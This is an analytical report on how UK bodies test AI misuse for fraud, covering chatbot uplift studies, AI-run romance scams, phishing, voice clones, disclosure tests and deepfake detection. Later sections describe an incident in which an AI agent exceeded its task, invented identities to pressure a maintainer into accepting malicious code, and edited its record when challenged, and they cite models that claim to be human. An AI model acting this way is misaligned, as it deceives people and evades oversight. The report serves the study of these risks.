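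The report also called for an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCA to collect data from police forces, keep a central database of the AI tools that criminals misuse, and look for what slows criminals' adoption of AI. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the researchers wanted police intelligence to inform the testing of AI models systematically. This would address a weakness in AISI's method, because questions written in an office may not resemble the ones offenders ask. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reported that the NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations.

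The Home Office's Public Safety Group commissioned a survey of AI products that criminals might use, because it did not want to wait until it had seen the crimes. The Accelerated Capability Environment carried out the survey and describes it in *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*. Its analysts studied image and video generators (including "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people), chatbots, voice cloners, and data-analysis tools that can pick out likely victims from large datasets. For each group, they looked at the main products, the risks, and the best safety measures that companies had adopted. The unit now writes a monthly newsletter on new products for more than 350 people in policing and law enforcement.

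AISI's three capabilities do not clearly cover the data-analysis tools. Such tools could help the invoice fraudster list firms that pay small bills without checking, which might be more useful than a better letter.

Police can learn about a tool from a survey of products before anyone has misused it, but they may also end up preparing for crimes that never happen. The database that the Turing researchers proposed, by contrast, would record only tools that had already done harm and that an investigator had identified. A threat model needs both kinds of evidence, and AISI, which works with the Home Office and law enforcement, is reasonably well placed to combine them.

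### What AISI has published since February 2026

AISI has published little on crime. In December 2025 it set out its approach to AI-generated CSAM. Five days later, *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director (Beaumont, 2025), listed the institute's ten main achievements of the year, and none concerned fraud, CSAM or the criminal misuse team. The long fraud study followed in February 2026, when AISI also announced a partnership on voice security with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech.

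Between then and 26 October 2026, AISI published 34 more blog posts, none of them about fraud or CSAM. About a third concerned hacking or cyber defence, and many of the others covered AI agents, oversight and testing methods. The closest to impersonation was RealityTest, published in June, which tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. The government's public priorities were similar. The measures announced that October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concern cyber defence, incidents involving autonomous agents and the loss of human control over AI.

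The team may have moved, since AISI's research page lists the fraud study by Mai and colleagues under "Societal Resilience", which the agenda treated as separate from criminal misuse. An AISI job advert also points to work that has yet to appear. It describes plans, within what it calls the team's misuse workstream, for threat models of AI-generated abuse imagery and a "Problem Book" of open technical questions.

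The AI Security Institute (AISI) may also be doing more than it publishes. It wrote in its agenda that the sensitivity of its work prevented it from publishing the full scope of its methods and aims, and it gives findings on criminal requests directly to developers. A lack of blog posts is therefore weak evidence that the testing has stopped. But secrecy alone does not explain why AISI publishes less about crime than about cyber, which is also sensitive. In 2026 it published assessments of the hacking abilities of named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it has published nothing comparable on how readily each new model helps with fraud.

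One good reason for caution is that a public ranking of models by how readily they assist with crime would show criminals which model to use. Security researchers have a similar problem with software flaws, and often tell the manufacturer first and publish once there is a fix. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, explored how to adapt that practice to weaknesses in AI safeguards. This approach would suit a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

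## Testing whether chatbots help with romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft

AISI's February 2026 study tested whether text chatbots give fraudsters anything useful that they could not find with a web search. Mai and colleagues sent more than 20,000 prompts to 14 language models, covering three crimes from initial planning to attempts to reach more victims, and concluded that the models offered little help. This finding is fairly narrow because it concerns only the information chatbots give fraudsters. Experiments in which the chatbot itself talks to the target are more worrying.

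The three crimes were CEO fraud, romance scams and identity theft. In a romance scam, the offender builds a relationship online and then asks for money. Identity theft means using someone else's personal details, for example to borrow in their name. According to AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the team chose these crimes because they are common and can do a lot of harm.

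### What the three crimes cost

People in the UK reported losing more than £102 million to romance fraud in 2025, about £9,500 each, according to Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*. Reports rose 29% to 10,784, though police think this is partly because victims are more willing to come forward. The banks' total, which counts customer payments they identify as romance fraud, rose 23% to £39.2 million, much lower than the police total, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

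Romance scam losses are at their highest on record and CEO fraud losses at a record low, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. UK Finance credits the fall in CEO fraud to banks' spending on prevention and to better-informed customers. Losses to identity fraud also fell, by 12% to £54 million, according to *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* from FICO, which sells fraud-detection software. Losses are a poor measure of how much AI helps offenders, because an offender who writes a more convincing email still gets nothing if the bank stops the payment.

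American losses are larger. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $929 million lost to romance and similar confidence frauds in 2025 and $3 billion to business email compromise, a wider category that includes CEO fraud. About $30 million of this $3 billion, or 1%, came from complaints recorded as involving AI. That share is best read as a minimum because, as PPC Land explains, FBI analysts counted a complaint only if the person filing it mentioned AI, and a clerk who pays a fake invoice rarely knows what software wrote the email.

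### How AISI built the test

The team started from section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, under which a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a representation they know is or might be untrue or misleading, intending to gain by it or cause someone a loss. This definition covers actions and intentions, so it still applies when criminals change their methods. The team added the offences in sections 6 and 7 of possessing, making or supplying articles for use in fraud, so the test also covers preparation.

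Mai and colleagues left out two other kinds of fraud, failing to disclose information and abusing a position of trust, because they thought these depended on human interaction and that AI was unlikely to help with them. That is debatable, since an embezzling bookkeeper abuses a position of trust, and AISI's earlier compliance test included a question about embezzlement.

From the law and the experience of investigators, the team drew up six stages:

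- **Planning:** choosing a scheme.
- **Reconnaissance:** gathering information about the target.
- **Falsification:** preparing the false identity or story.
- **Engagement:** contacting the victim and carrying out the fraud.
- **Evasion:** avoiding detection.
- **Scaling:** repeating the fraud on more victims.

There is no separate stage for receiving the money and moving it on, the step that limited the invoice fraudster in the earlier example.

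Police specialists and policy officials reviewed the work at six points. They checked the map of the crime against their experience, judged whether the scenarios represented priority threats, and suggested limits on what each type of offender could do. They then examined the prompts and the scoring scales, and scored some answers themselves. Their involvement makes the test more realistic than one that researchers write alone, although police know most about the offenders who come to their attention.

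Each task is a fixed series of 12 prompts, or an average of two per stage. The tasks vary in four ways:

- There are three crimes.
- There are three types of offender, from a lone amateur to an organised group.
- There are two framings. In one the criminal purpose is plain, and in the other the requests look innocent when read separately.
- There are three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. AISI varied these to see whether simple instructions could switch off a model's refusals.

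Multiplying these gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 tasks for each model configuration, meaning a model with a particular setting, such as a limit on how much it reasons before it answers. The study ran 1,674 tasks, which implies 31 configurations, and each task had 12 prompts, for a total of 20,088 answers. The paper's appendix lists 14 models but has rows for only 30 configurations, which would give 19,440 answers. A difference of one configuration would hardly change the results.

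The mix of models matters more, because 17 of the 30 listed configurations are versions of Anthropic's Claude and only two are uncensored models. An average over all the answers therefore mostly reflects one careful developer's products.

The answers also came from at most 3 × 3 × 2 × 12 = 216 different prompts, not counting the system prompts. The team ran each prompt 93 times across the various configurations and system prompts.

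### How the answers were scored

A separate language model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures whether an offender could use the answer directly. Information access measures whether the answer goes beyond what experts think a web search would provide.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 2 | High-level information only | About what a basic web search gives |
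| 3 | More than that, but not ready to use | More than a basic search, but no specialised insight |
| 4 to 6 | Looks ready to use, increasingly so | Specialised insight, increasingly strong |

An answer can score high on one scale and low on the other. A chatbot might write a business letter that is ready to send but contains nothing a search would not find, or give an obscure fact about banking that leaves the offender with all the work still to do.

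The automatic grades agreed strongly with those of human experts on actionability, such as whether a letter is ready to send. They agreed less well on information access, which is harder to judge because it requires guessing what a determined stranger could find online. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that some high scores may be grading errors.

### What the models provided

On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 (94% credible interval 88.3% to 88.7%). On information access, 67.5% did (67.2% to 67.8%). A credible interval is the range in which the true value probably lies, given the statistical model. These intervals are narrow because there were so many answers, but they do not account for the possibility that the 216 prompts are a poor sample of what fraudsters ask.

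AISI says the low-scoring answers create the same level of risk as a basic internet search. Most answers fell into that group, but 32.5% scored 3 or more for information access. Only 5% to 7% of answers looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, so about a quarter must have scored exactly 3 for information, which is somewhat better than a basic search. If those grades are right, the models helped more with finding information than the headline suggests, though the grader was less reliable on this scale.

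The team fitted an ordered logistic regression, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, to estimate each factor's separate influence on the scores. The table gives the gap between the most and least helpful option for each factor. The gaps are in log-odds, not points on the six-point scale, but they can be compared within each column.

| Factor | Gap in actionability | Gap in information access |
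|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.82 | 2.98 |
| Framing | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Crime | 1.92 | 1.01 |
| Type of offender | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| System prompt | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Changing the system prompt made no credible difference. Making a request look innocent raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The effect was largest for identity theft, the most technical of the three scenarios, where the average information score rose from 1.25, close to complete refusal, to 2.39. When the criminal purpose was obvious, models gave slightly more information about CEO fraud (1.53) and romance scams (1.35) than about identity theft. Requests for help persuading people are harder to distinguish from ordinary requests.

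The type of offender made little difference because the models responded mainly to the request rather than to the skill of the person making it. The type of offender may still matter, since the scales measure the text and not how much it helps the person reading it.

The choice of model had the largest effect on actionability. Under the innocent-looking framing, predicted scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval 1.35 to 1.58) to 3.26 for a small uncensored version of Meta's Llama (3.03 to 3.50). Mai and colleagues write that even the most helpful models rarely scored above 2, but the Llama model could average 3.26 on a six-point scale only if nearly a third of its answers did. The highest score for information access was 3.11, for an ordinary commercial model from the French company Mistral. An offender can choose the most helpful model, so the highest scores are a better guide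 to risk than the average.

Across all models, 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more on actionability, compared with 22.5% for the two uncensored models. If every configuration answered the same number of prompts, the uncensored models produced about a quarter of the high-scoring answers (roughly 290 of 1,125), and models as their developers released them produced the rest. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's claim that the best answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

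Removing a model's refusals does not remove everything it learned in safety training. One uncensored model gave a would-be romance scammer what he had asked for, then advised him to be honest and not to invent a persona. The grader scored the answer 4 for actionability and 3 for information.

### How far the evidence supports "little assistance"

Mai and colleagues list the lack of a group working with web search alone among the study's limitations. Experts instead used their intuition to decide what a search would produce. Biologists have made this comparison directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. On one virology test, the average scores were 0.277 with AI and 0.051 with only the internet. But on a virology test that asked for long answers, the two groups did about equally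 well, with the internet group slightly ahead. An expert would have found it hard to guess both results in advance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a stricter design. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to use either AI or the internet alone and observed them in a real laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. A fraud trial would need far less equipment. Volunteers could plan a scheme against an invented company, with or without a chatbot, so no one would have to be deceived or lose money. Fraud investigators could then grade the plans without knowing who had used a chatbot.

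The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real offender can follow up a promising answer, drop a line of questioning that fails, or ask again. One reasoning model refused a prompt in one run and gave technical details in response to the same prompt in another. If a model gives a useful answer to a request one time in ten, its average score will be low, but someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one useful answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

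AISI also made only modest efforts to get round the models' safeguards. This is a reasonable way to imitate a casual offender, but it doesn't show what a determined one could achieve. Ten days before publishing the fraud study, AISI announced that its red team had developed an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. Among the models that can reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more helpful answers to criminal requests.

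AISI's comparison of models only partly supports its conclusion that "Safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk." Larger and newer models were no more helpful than others, and two small uncensored models were more helpful than much stronger ones. But the strongest models in the study all had their safety training in place, so the test could not show how much they would help without it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that in its hacking tests, AISI turns off developers' misuse filters to find out what a model can do. Without a similar test for fraud, the evidence shows that refusals prevent models from giving a great deal of help, but not how much they could give if they didn't refuse. This gap matters more as open-weight models improve, because someone will eventually remove the refusals from a stronger one.

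Mai and colleagues narrowed their claim after publication. In the abstract of the first version, which was still on AISI's website in June 2026, they asked whether language models "can assist complex criminal activity" and concluded that the risk was low. In the revised abstract, they ask how far models can "provide useful information" for such activity and report "relatively minimal uplift" through information when the user does not make extensive efforts to defeat the safeguards. The revised claim fits the evidence better because risk depends on how many people use a model, what else they use it for and how well banks respond, and the study measured none of these.

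The press had already reported the broader version. The regulatory news service MLex repeated the comparison with a basic internet search in *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), but also pointed out that AISI had not tested AI agents.

The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, using only text. Mai and colleagues note that much reported AI-related fraud involves synthetic images and video. They also say that more common frauds could give different results from the three they chose. Forged documents, for instance, account for 30% of false bank account applications.

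### When the chatbot does the talking

AISI tests the chatbot as an adviser to the offender. A chatbot can also do the offender's work, which may not require specialised knowledge of crime.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 22 volunteers who thought the study was about online friendships. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with a person and an AI agent posing as a person. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and about four (18%) agreed when the person did. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

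The AI succeeded largely because volunteers enjoyed talking to it. They described it as attentive and positive, and one called it "almost addictive". It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but volunteers accepted its excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

For its conversations, the agent mainly used Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the models that AISI tested. A model could give little useful information about romance scams in AISI's study and still be good at gaining a stranger's trust. A kind message about someone's bad day contains no criminal information, so there is no obvious reason for a model to refuse to write it.

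The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Besides the small sample, the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and a professional scammer with months of practice might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the tool. The researchers told everyone to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so neither partner had to get a stranger to reply, as a scammer must. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone savings. On the other hand, the volunteers were mostly from a university community and probably knew more about technology than many victims do.

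Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to take part. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies to victims. None of these tasks requires advice on how to run a scam, because managers already supply the scripts and training.

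A more basic problem is that capability tests leave out cost and scale. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff spent their time making contact with victims and building trust. If translation and drafting tools let each of them handle twice as many conversations, the operation could approach twice as many victims even if its messages were no better. AISI's scores would not change, because they measure the quality of each answer and not how many answers an offender can use.

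Cost also explains why the gangs had not replaced their workers. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. The most skilled people took over to extract the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect that to continue even if machines handle the earlier stages. Falling prices could make the models cheaper than trafficked labour even if their abilities do not improve. A threat model of romance scams should therefore track what an hour of convincing conversation costs, which AISI's two scales do not measure.

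The same friendliness makes these conversations hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance scams. None of the filters correctly flagged any of the scams, although one filter caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams. The filters checked messages one at a time, and the early stages of a romance scam are mostly pleasant small talk. As with fake invoices, a developer is more likely to detect a scam if it monitors the whole account.

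### What happens when people receive AI-written emails

Other researchers have tested phishing, in which a scammer sends a fraudulent message to get someone to click a link or reveal information. Scammers use phishing in both CEO impersonation and identity theft.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link, or about one volunteer for every 22 emails sent. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

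These were real clicks by the kind of people fraudsters target, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion of a text. But nobody in the study received human-written emails, so the 11% does not show whether AI made the messages more effective. A click is also only the first step in a fraud. One of the twelve, a retired 85-year-old doctor, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

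*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared existing phishing emails with emails that AI had tailored to individuals using their public social media posts. Separate groups of participants, with about equal knowledge of phishing, rated each type. They gave the AI emails 4.17 for realism and the others 3.77. The more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious people found it. The result is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of personal detail. A patient human who had read the same posts might have written equally realistic emails.

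In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), researchers tried to isolate the effect of detail by having AI write phishing messages with four increasing levels of information about the target's workplace. They asked participants how convincing each message was and what they would do about it. Participants knew the messages were simulated and only stated their intentions, so the researchers do not treat the answers as an estimate of how many people would actually click.

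The experiments give good reason to think that current models can write messages and hold conversations that people believe, but much weaker evidence that they do this better than a competent criminal. AI might still be useful to scammers if it is about as good and much cheaper.

### Uncensored models in criminal services

The number of uncensored models and who uses them matter if these models are the most helpful to fraudsters. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the family relationships among 17,104 language models on the hosting site Hugging Face and classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each.

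These figures overstate the number of tools made for crime. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any as well as those retrained to stop refusing requests. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that many people build on. Download counts also don't show why people downloaded a model, and one person or program can download the same model many times.

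The evidence of actual misuse is smaller in scale. The researchers found 52 web services and 229 open-source applications built on uncensored models, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Most activity involved sexual role-play, uncensored chat, hacking or malicious code. Experienced users on the forums helped newcomers build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale. The study focused on four kinds of misuse that did not include fraud, so it cannot show how many scammers use these models.

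Evidence about scammers suggests that many do not need uncensored models. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, and Hughes and colleagues found that offenders mostly used mainstream products. Someone who wants a love letter translated into Spanish has little reason to install a weaker, uncensored model. Such models matter more for requests that a mainstream chatbot would refuse. This limits what developers can achieve with better refusals, because mainstream chatbots will still help with routine requests and scammers can take the most explicit ones to uncensored models.

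### Whether the top scores are still out of reach

When AISI designed its two scales, it considered the highest levels beyond what models could do. An incident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they still are.

AISI tested AI agents on a hacking exercise, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

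The agent's actions correspond closely to four of the six stages in the fraud study (reconnaissance, falsification, engagement and evasion), although this was not fraud for money. The models in that study only answered questions about these stages, whereas the agent carried them out one after another and adapted when it met resistance.

The attempt also failed, because a human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The conditions differed from those in which the public uses these models, and AISI was not sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. One sustained attempt by one agent does not establish how often an agent would succeed against the targets of romance scams or executive impersonation, who may be less watchful than a programmer reviewing a stranger's code.

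Even so, the incident suggests that results from 2025 models may no longer apply. AISI could cheaply put the same prompts to current models to see whether their advice has improved, and it offers the prompts, detailed scales and code to verified researchers. To find out whether an agent can now run a scam, testers would have to give it a simulated victim, a budget and several weeks, and count how much money it obtained.

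## Impersonation by cloned voices, video and AI agents

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and a deepfake is a fake image, video or recording that AI has produced or altered. An offender can use either to exploit the trust a victim already has in a boss, a son or a bank manager, rather than having to win that trust as a stranger. AISI's fraud study covered this kind of impersonation only in writing, through its CEO fraud scenario.

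Suppose the invoice fraudster from the earlier example phones a bookkeeper in the voice of her managing director and tells her to pay a bill today. He needs a recording of the director, software that replies fast enough to avoid strange pauses, and a channel on which the director might really call. The bookkeeper may also follow a rule that works however good the voice is, such as ringing the director back on a number she already has. If he convinces her, he still needs a bank account to receive the money.

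Getting a voice sample is no longer much of an obstacle to cloning. Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a cheap commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025).

Delay is more of a problem. An offender can avoid it by playing a recording, as a political consultant did in January 2024. An estimated tens of thousands of voters received a 40-second call imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. But with a recording, the offender can't answer the bookkeeper when she asks which invoice he means. He could speak to her himself through software that changes his voice, but then he could make only one call at a time. A language model could handle many calls at once by choosing the words for a voice tool to speak, but it would add to the delay and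 would have to keep up the impersonation when asked something unexpected.

A phone call hides the offender's face, and the victim may blame any oddness on a bad connection. Live video is harder to fake but probably more persuasive. Barrington and colleagues cite a finance worker who paid $25 million after a video call with a deepfake chief financial officer.

To measure the uplift from voice cloning, an analyst would have to compare a fraudster who uses a clone with one who rings up, claims to be the director and blames a sore throat for sounding different. Ringing the director back on a known number defeats both equally well. Better clones should therefore make little difference to a firm that always rings back, but a family without that habit may depend entirely on recognising the voice.

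### How often people notice a fake

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of voice clips to 304 people, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both without knowing that some clips were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would give 50%.

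The test with pairs is more relevant to impersonation, because a bookkeeper on the phone asks herself whether the caller is her director and may never consider whether it is a machine. The single-clip test shows how well she could detect a clone once she was suspicious. Someone who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would fail to catch about four in ten clones and would hang up on a third of genuine callers.

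*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, each based on about four minutes of speech. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Those listeners judged only 39% of AI voices that did not copy a particular person to be human, so with these tools, clones of real people were more convincing than invented voices.

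Some features of the experiments make the clones seem more convincing than they might be in a real call. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, and edited out breaths and other noises from both the real and fake recordings, which removed clues that listeners might have used. In both studies, the listeners also didn't know the speakers. A mother might notice a clone of her son's voice that would fool a stranger.

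Other features bias the results the other way, making people seem better at detecting cloned voices than they would be in practice. The listeners gave the task their full attention, which a frightened parent or a busy clerk may not. The voices are also old for this technology, since Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024 and Barrington and colleagues published in March 2025. It is hard to say how these biases balance out, but relying on anyone's ear to detect a clone would be unwise.

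Longer conversations may help listeners detect cloned voices. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, 30 listeners had a median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This is sensible, but their clones repeated what a real person had already said, so the experiment does not show how well listeners would do against a system that makes up its own answers.

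Training people to recognise fake speech has been less promising. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that listeners' brains began to respond differently to fake speech after brief practice, but the listeners got no better at identifying it. The paper presents this as a reason to develop more specialised training. Until such training exists, a public campaign would probably do more good by teaching people to ring back than by teaching them what to listen for.

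The evidence on video is thinner and less consistent. Barrington and colleagues summarise older studies, some of which found that people did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking, while one using political speeches found accuracy of 80% or more. Most viewers already know how a famous politician talks, which may have helped. *The deepfake reality*, a survey by Veriff, found that people did barely better than chance and had the most difficulty with video, but Veriff sells identity checks and has an obvious interest in that result. None of these studies tested people on a live video call with an imitation of someone they knew, the situation most relevant to a fraud like the $25 million one.

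### AISI's plans and its partnership with ElevenLabs

In mid-2025, AISI said it was building tests of criminal uses of AI across different media, and advertised for a scientist and an engineer to work on them. As of 26 October 2026, AISI's blog listed no results on how well any model imitates a particular person's voice or face.

Its main step towards such evidence is an agreement with ElevenLabs, whose software Barrington and Lavan used. Under the agreement, announced in February 2026, ElevenLabs is giving the government access to its most advanced voice models for three years. Researchers will study how well people can tell a human from an AI agent in natural, back-and-forth conversation, and whether people reveal more or less information depending on which they think they are talking to. AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* also lists effects on trust as a research topic.

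These studies would fill a gap, since the published experiments used recordings. But someone who doesn't notice that a caller is an AI won't necessarily mistake it for her boss. To measure impersonation, researchers would also have to clone the voice of someone the participant knows, with that person's consent, and see whether the participant complies with the caller's requests.

ElevenLabs says it blocks the cloning of politicians' and celebrities' voices, requires verification before a customer clones a voice, and offers a tool that recognises audio made with its system. Verification matters more for most victims, because a list of famous voices would not protect the managing director of a small firm. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake*, reported that the company also suspended the account behind the fake Biden call, but voters had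 already heard it by then. AISI mentions safeguards as a subject for the partnership, though neither announcement includes a commitment to measure how often ElevenLabs' safeguards fail.

The government also has other interests in the company. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), which ministers agreed in June, continues the voice research and includes plans to explore AI in public services and encourage the company to invest in Britain. It is voluntary and has no legal force. These interests don't mean that AISI's findings will be biased, but publishing the study designs in advance and all the results afterwards would make the findings easier to trust.

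### Do AI systems admit to being AI?

The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act both require AI systems to disclose what they are in some form. AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, began by surveying 503 people in the UK, of whom 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or a machine. About 90% of the experiences they described involved commercial services such as customer support. Scams were rare in the survey, so the team added 50 Reddit discussions in which people described suspicious dating profiles and financial frauds.

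The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries a set of imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. They typed or spoke 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. Only 31% of the replies asked directly whether the other party was human. Others asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?") or proposed something a machine might not be able to do, such as a video call. People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match.

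For the main test, the team used only the direct questions. It gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or a romantic match, and asked it a participant's question. Another model graded whether the answer disclosed that the speaker was an AI, avoided the question or claimed to be human. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, which suggests that developers can improve this behaviour.

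The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, accounting for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. Models also disclosed less often in scam scenarios than in customer service, although their instructions didn't mention disclosure.

The most important result for fraud is that disclosure fell sharply when models were told not to reveal that they were AI. In a further test of the three models in each medium that disclosed this most often, adding that one-sentence instruction cut the disclosure rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed nearly 90% of the time when it had no role to play, but less than 5% of the time with the instruction. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* likewise found that all eight leading models tested hid their identity when told to, and that seven claimed to be human without any such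 instruction when the task rewarded it.

A scammer would naturally give that instruction. If 31% of victims asked directly and the model then disclosed between 3% and 27% of the time, the question would expose the scam in only about 1% to 8% of conversations. This is a rough estimate, because real victims may ask more than once or become suspicious when a video call is refused. Still, it shows that victims can't rely on the model to answer honestly when a criminal writes its instructions. Developers could train their models to disclose regardless of instructions, but that wouldn't help with an open-weight model that someone had retrained.

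*RealityTest* does not measure whether a system can imitate a particular person, whether people believe its answers, or whether they lose money. Asking a caller whether they are an AI also doesn't help against a human offender speaking through a cloned voice, who can truthfully say no. Better disclosure might even help some scammers, because if people got used to honest companies' systems identifying themselves, they might find a caller who said "I'm human" more convincing.

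### False identities without a human criminal

During AISI's tests in July 2026, an AI agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. No criminal was directing it, and AISI concluded that it deceived people to complete its assigned task. When someone challenged it, the agent considered adopting a new identity. It also left behind accounts, with instructions, that later agents found and used.

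A threat model of fraud usually starts with an offender who wants money, and many defences depend on finding and banning that person. In this incident, the user was a government tester with a legitimate purpose, so there was nobody to ban. The incident is weaker evidence about impersonating real people, because the agent used made-up people and written messages. It did not copy a real colleague's voice, so it could not exploit anyone's existing trust. The maintainer stopped it by judging the code, without having to work out who was behind the accounts. A bookkeeper who checks the payment itself, regardless of who seems to be asking for it, is protected in the same way.

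### The Home Office's trials of detection software

The Home Office has concentrated on software that detects deepfakes. In 2024 it helped organise a challenge that gave teams eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic files to develop detection methods. According to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, the organisers received 17 submissions, and four teams' tools went on to benchmark tests and user trials. The organisers concluded that data closer to real operations would have helped. This limitation is serious because a detector that does well on clean files can fail on a compressed phone clip.

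A second challenge followed in January 2026. Microsoft hosted a four-day live event for more than 350 participants, including Interpol and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They had to identify real, fake and partly altered media in scenarios that included impersonation and forged documents. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes both the event and benchmark tests.

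The government then announced a permanent framework for evaluating detection tools against fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* lists the Alan Turing Institute and the tax authority among the partners and states that the results will set new standards for industry. The government does not appear to have published any results yet. Common tests would be useful because the market is young and, according to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*, needs more standardised accuracy testing.

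The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* estimates that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Ministers use the 2025 figure to show the scale of the problem, but it may be an earlier forecast rather than a count, because the account of the 2024 challenge gives the same number as a projection for 2025. The figure also includes deepfakes of every kind and does not show how many were part of a fraud.

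Even a good detector may not help the person on the phone. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection methods work on a finished recording, and that monitoring live calls would raise privacy concerns. Live monitoring could also produce too many false alarms. Suppose software on a phone network is right 99% of the time and one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. In a million calls, it would catch 99 of the 100 clones but also flag 9,999 genuine calls, or about a hundred for every clone. People would soon ignore the warnings. Police examining a suspicious recording have more time and a much higher chance that it is fake, so the Home Office's work is likely to help them first.

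### Specialist tools and early access

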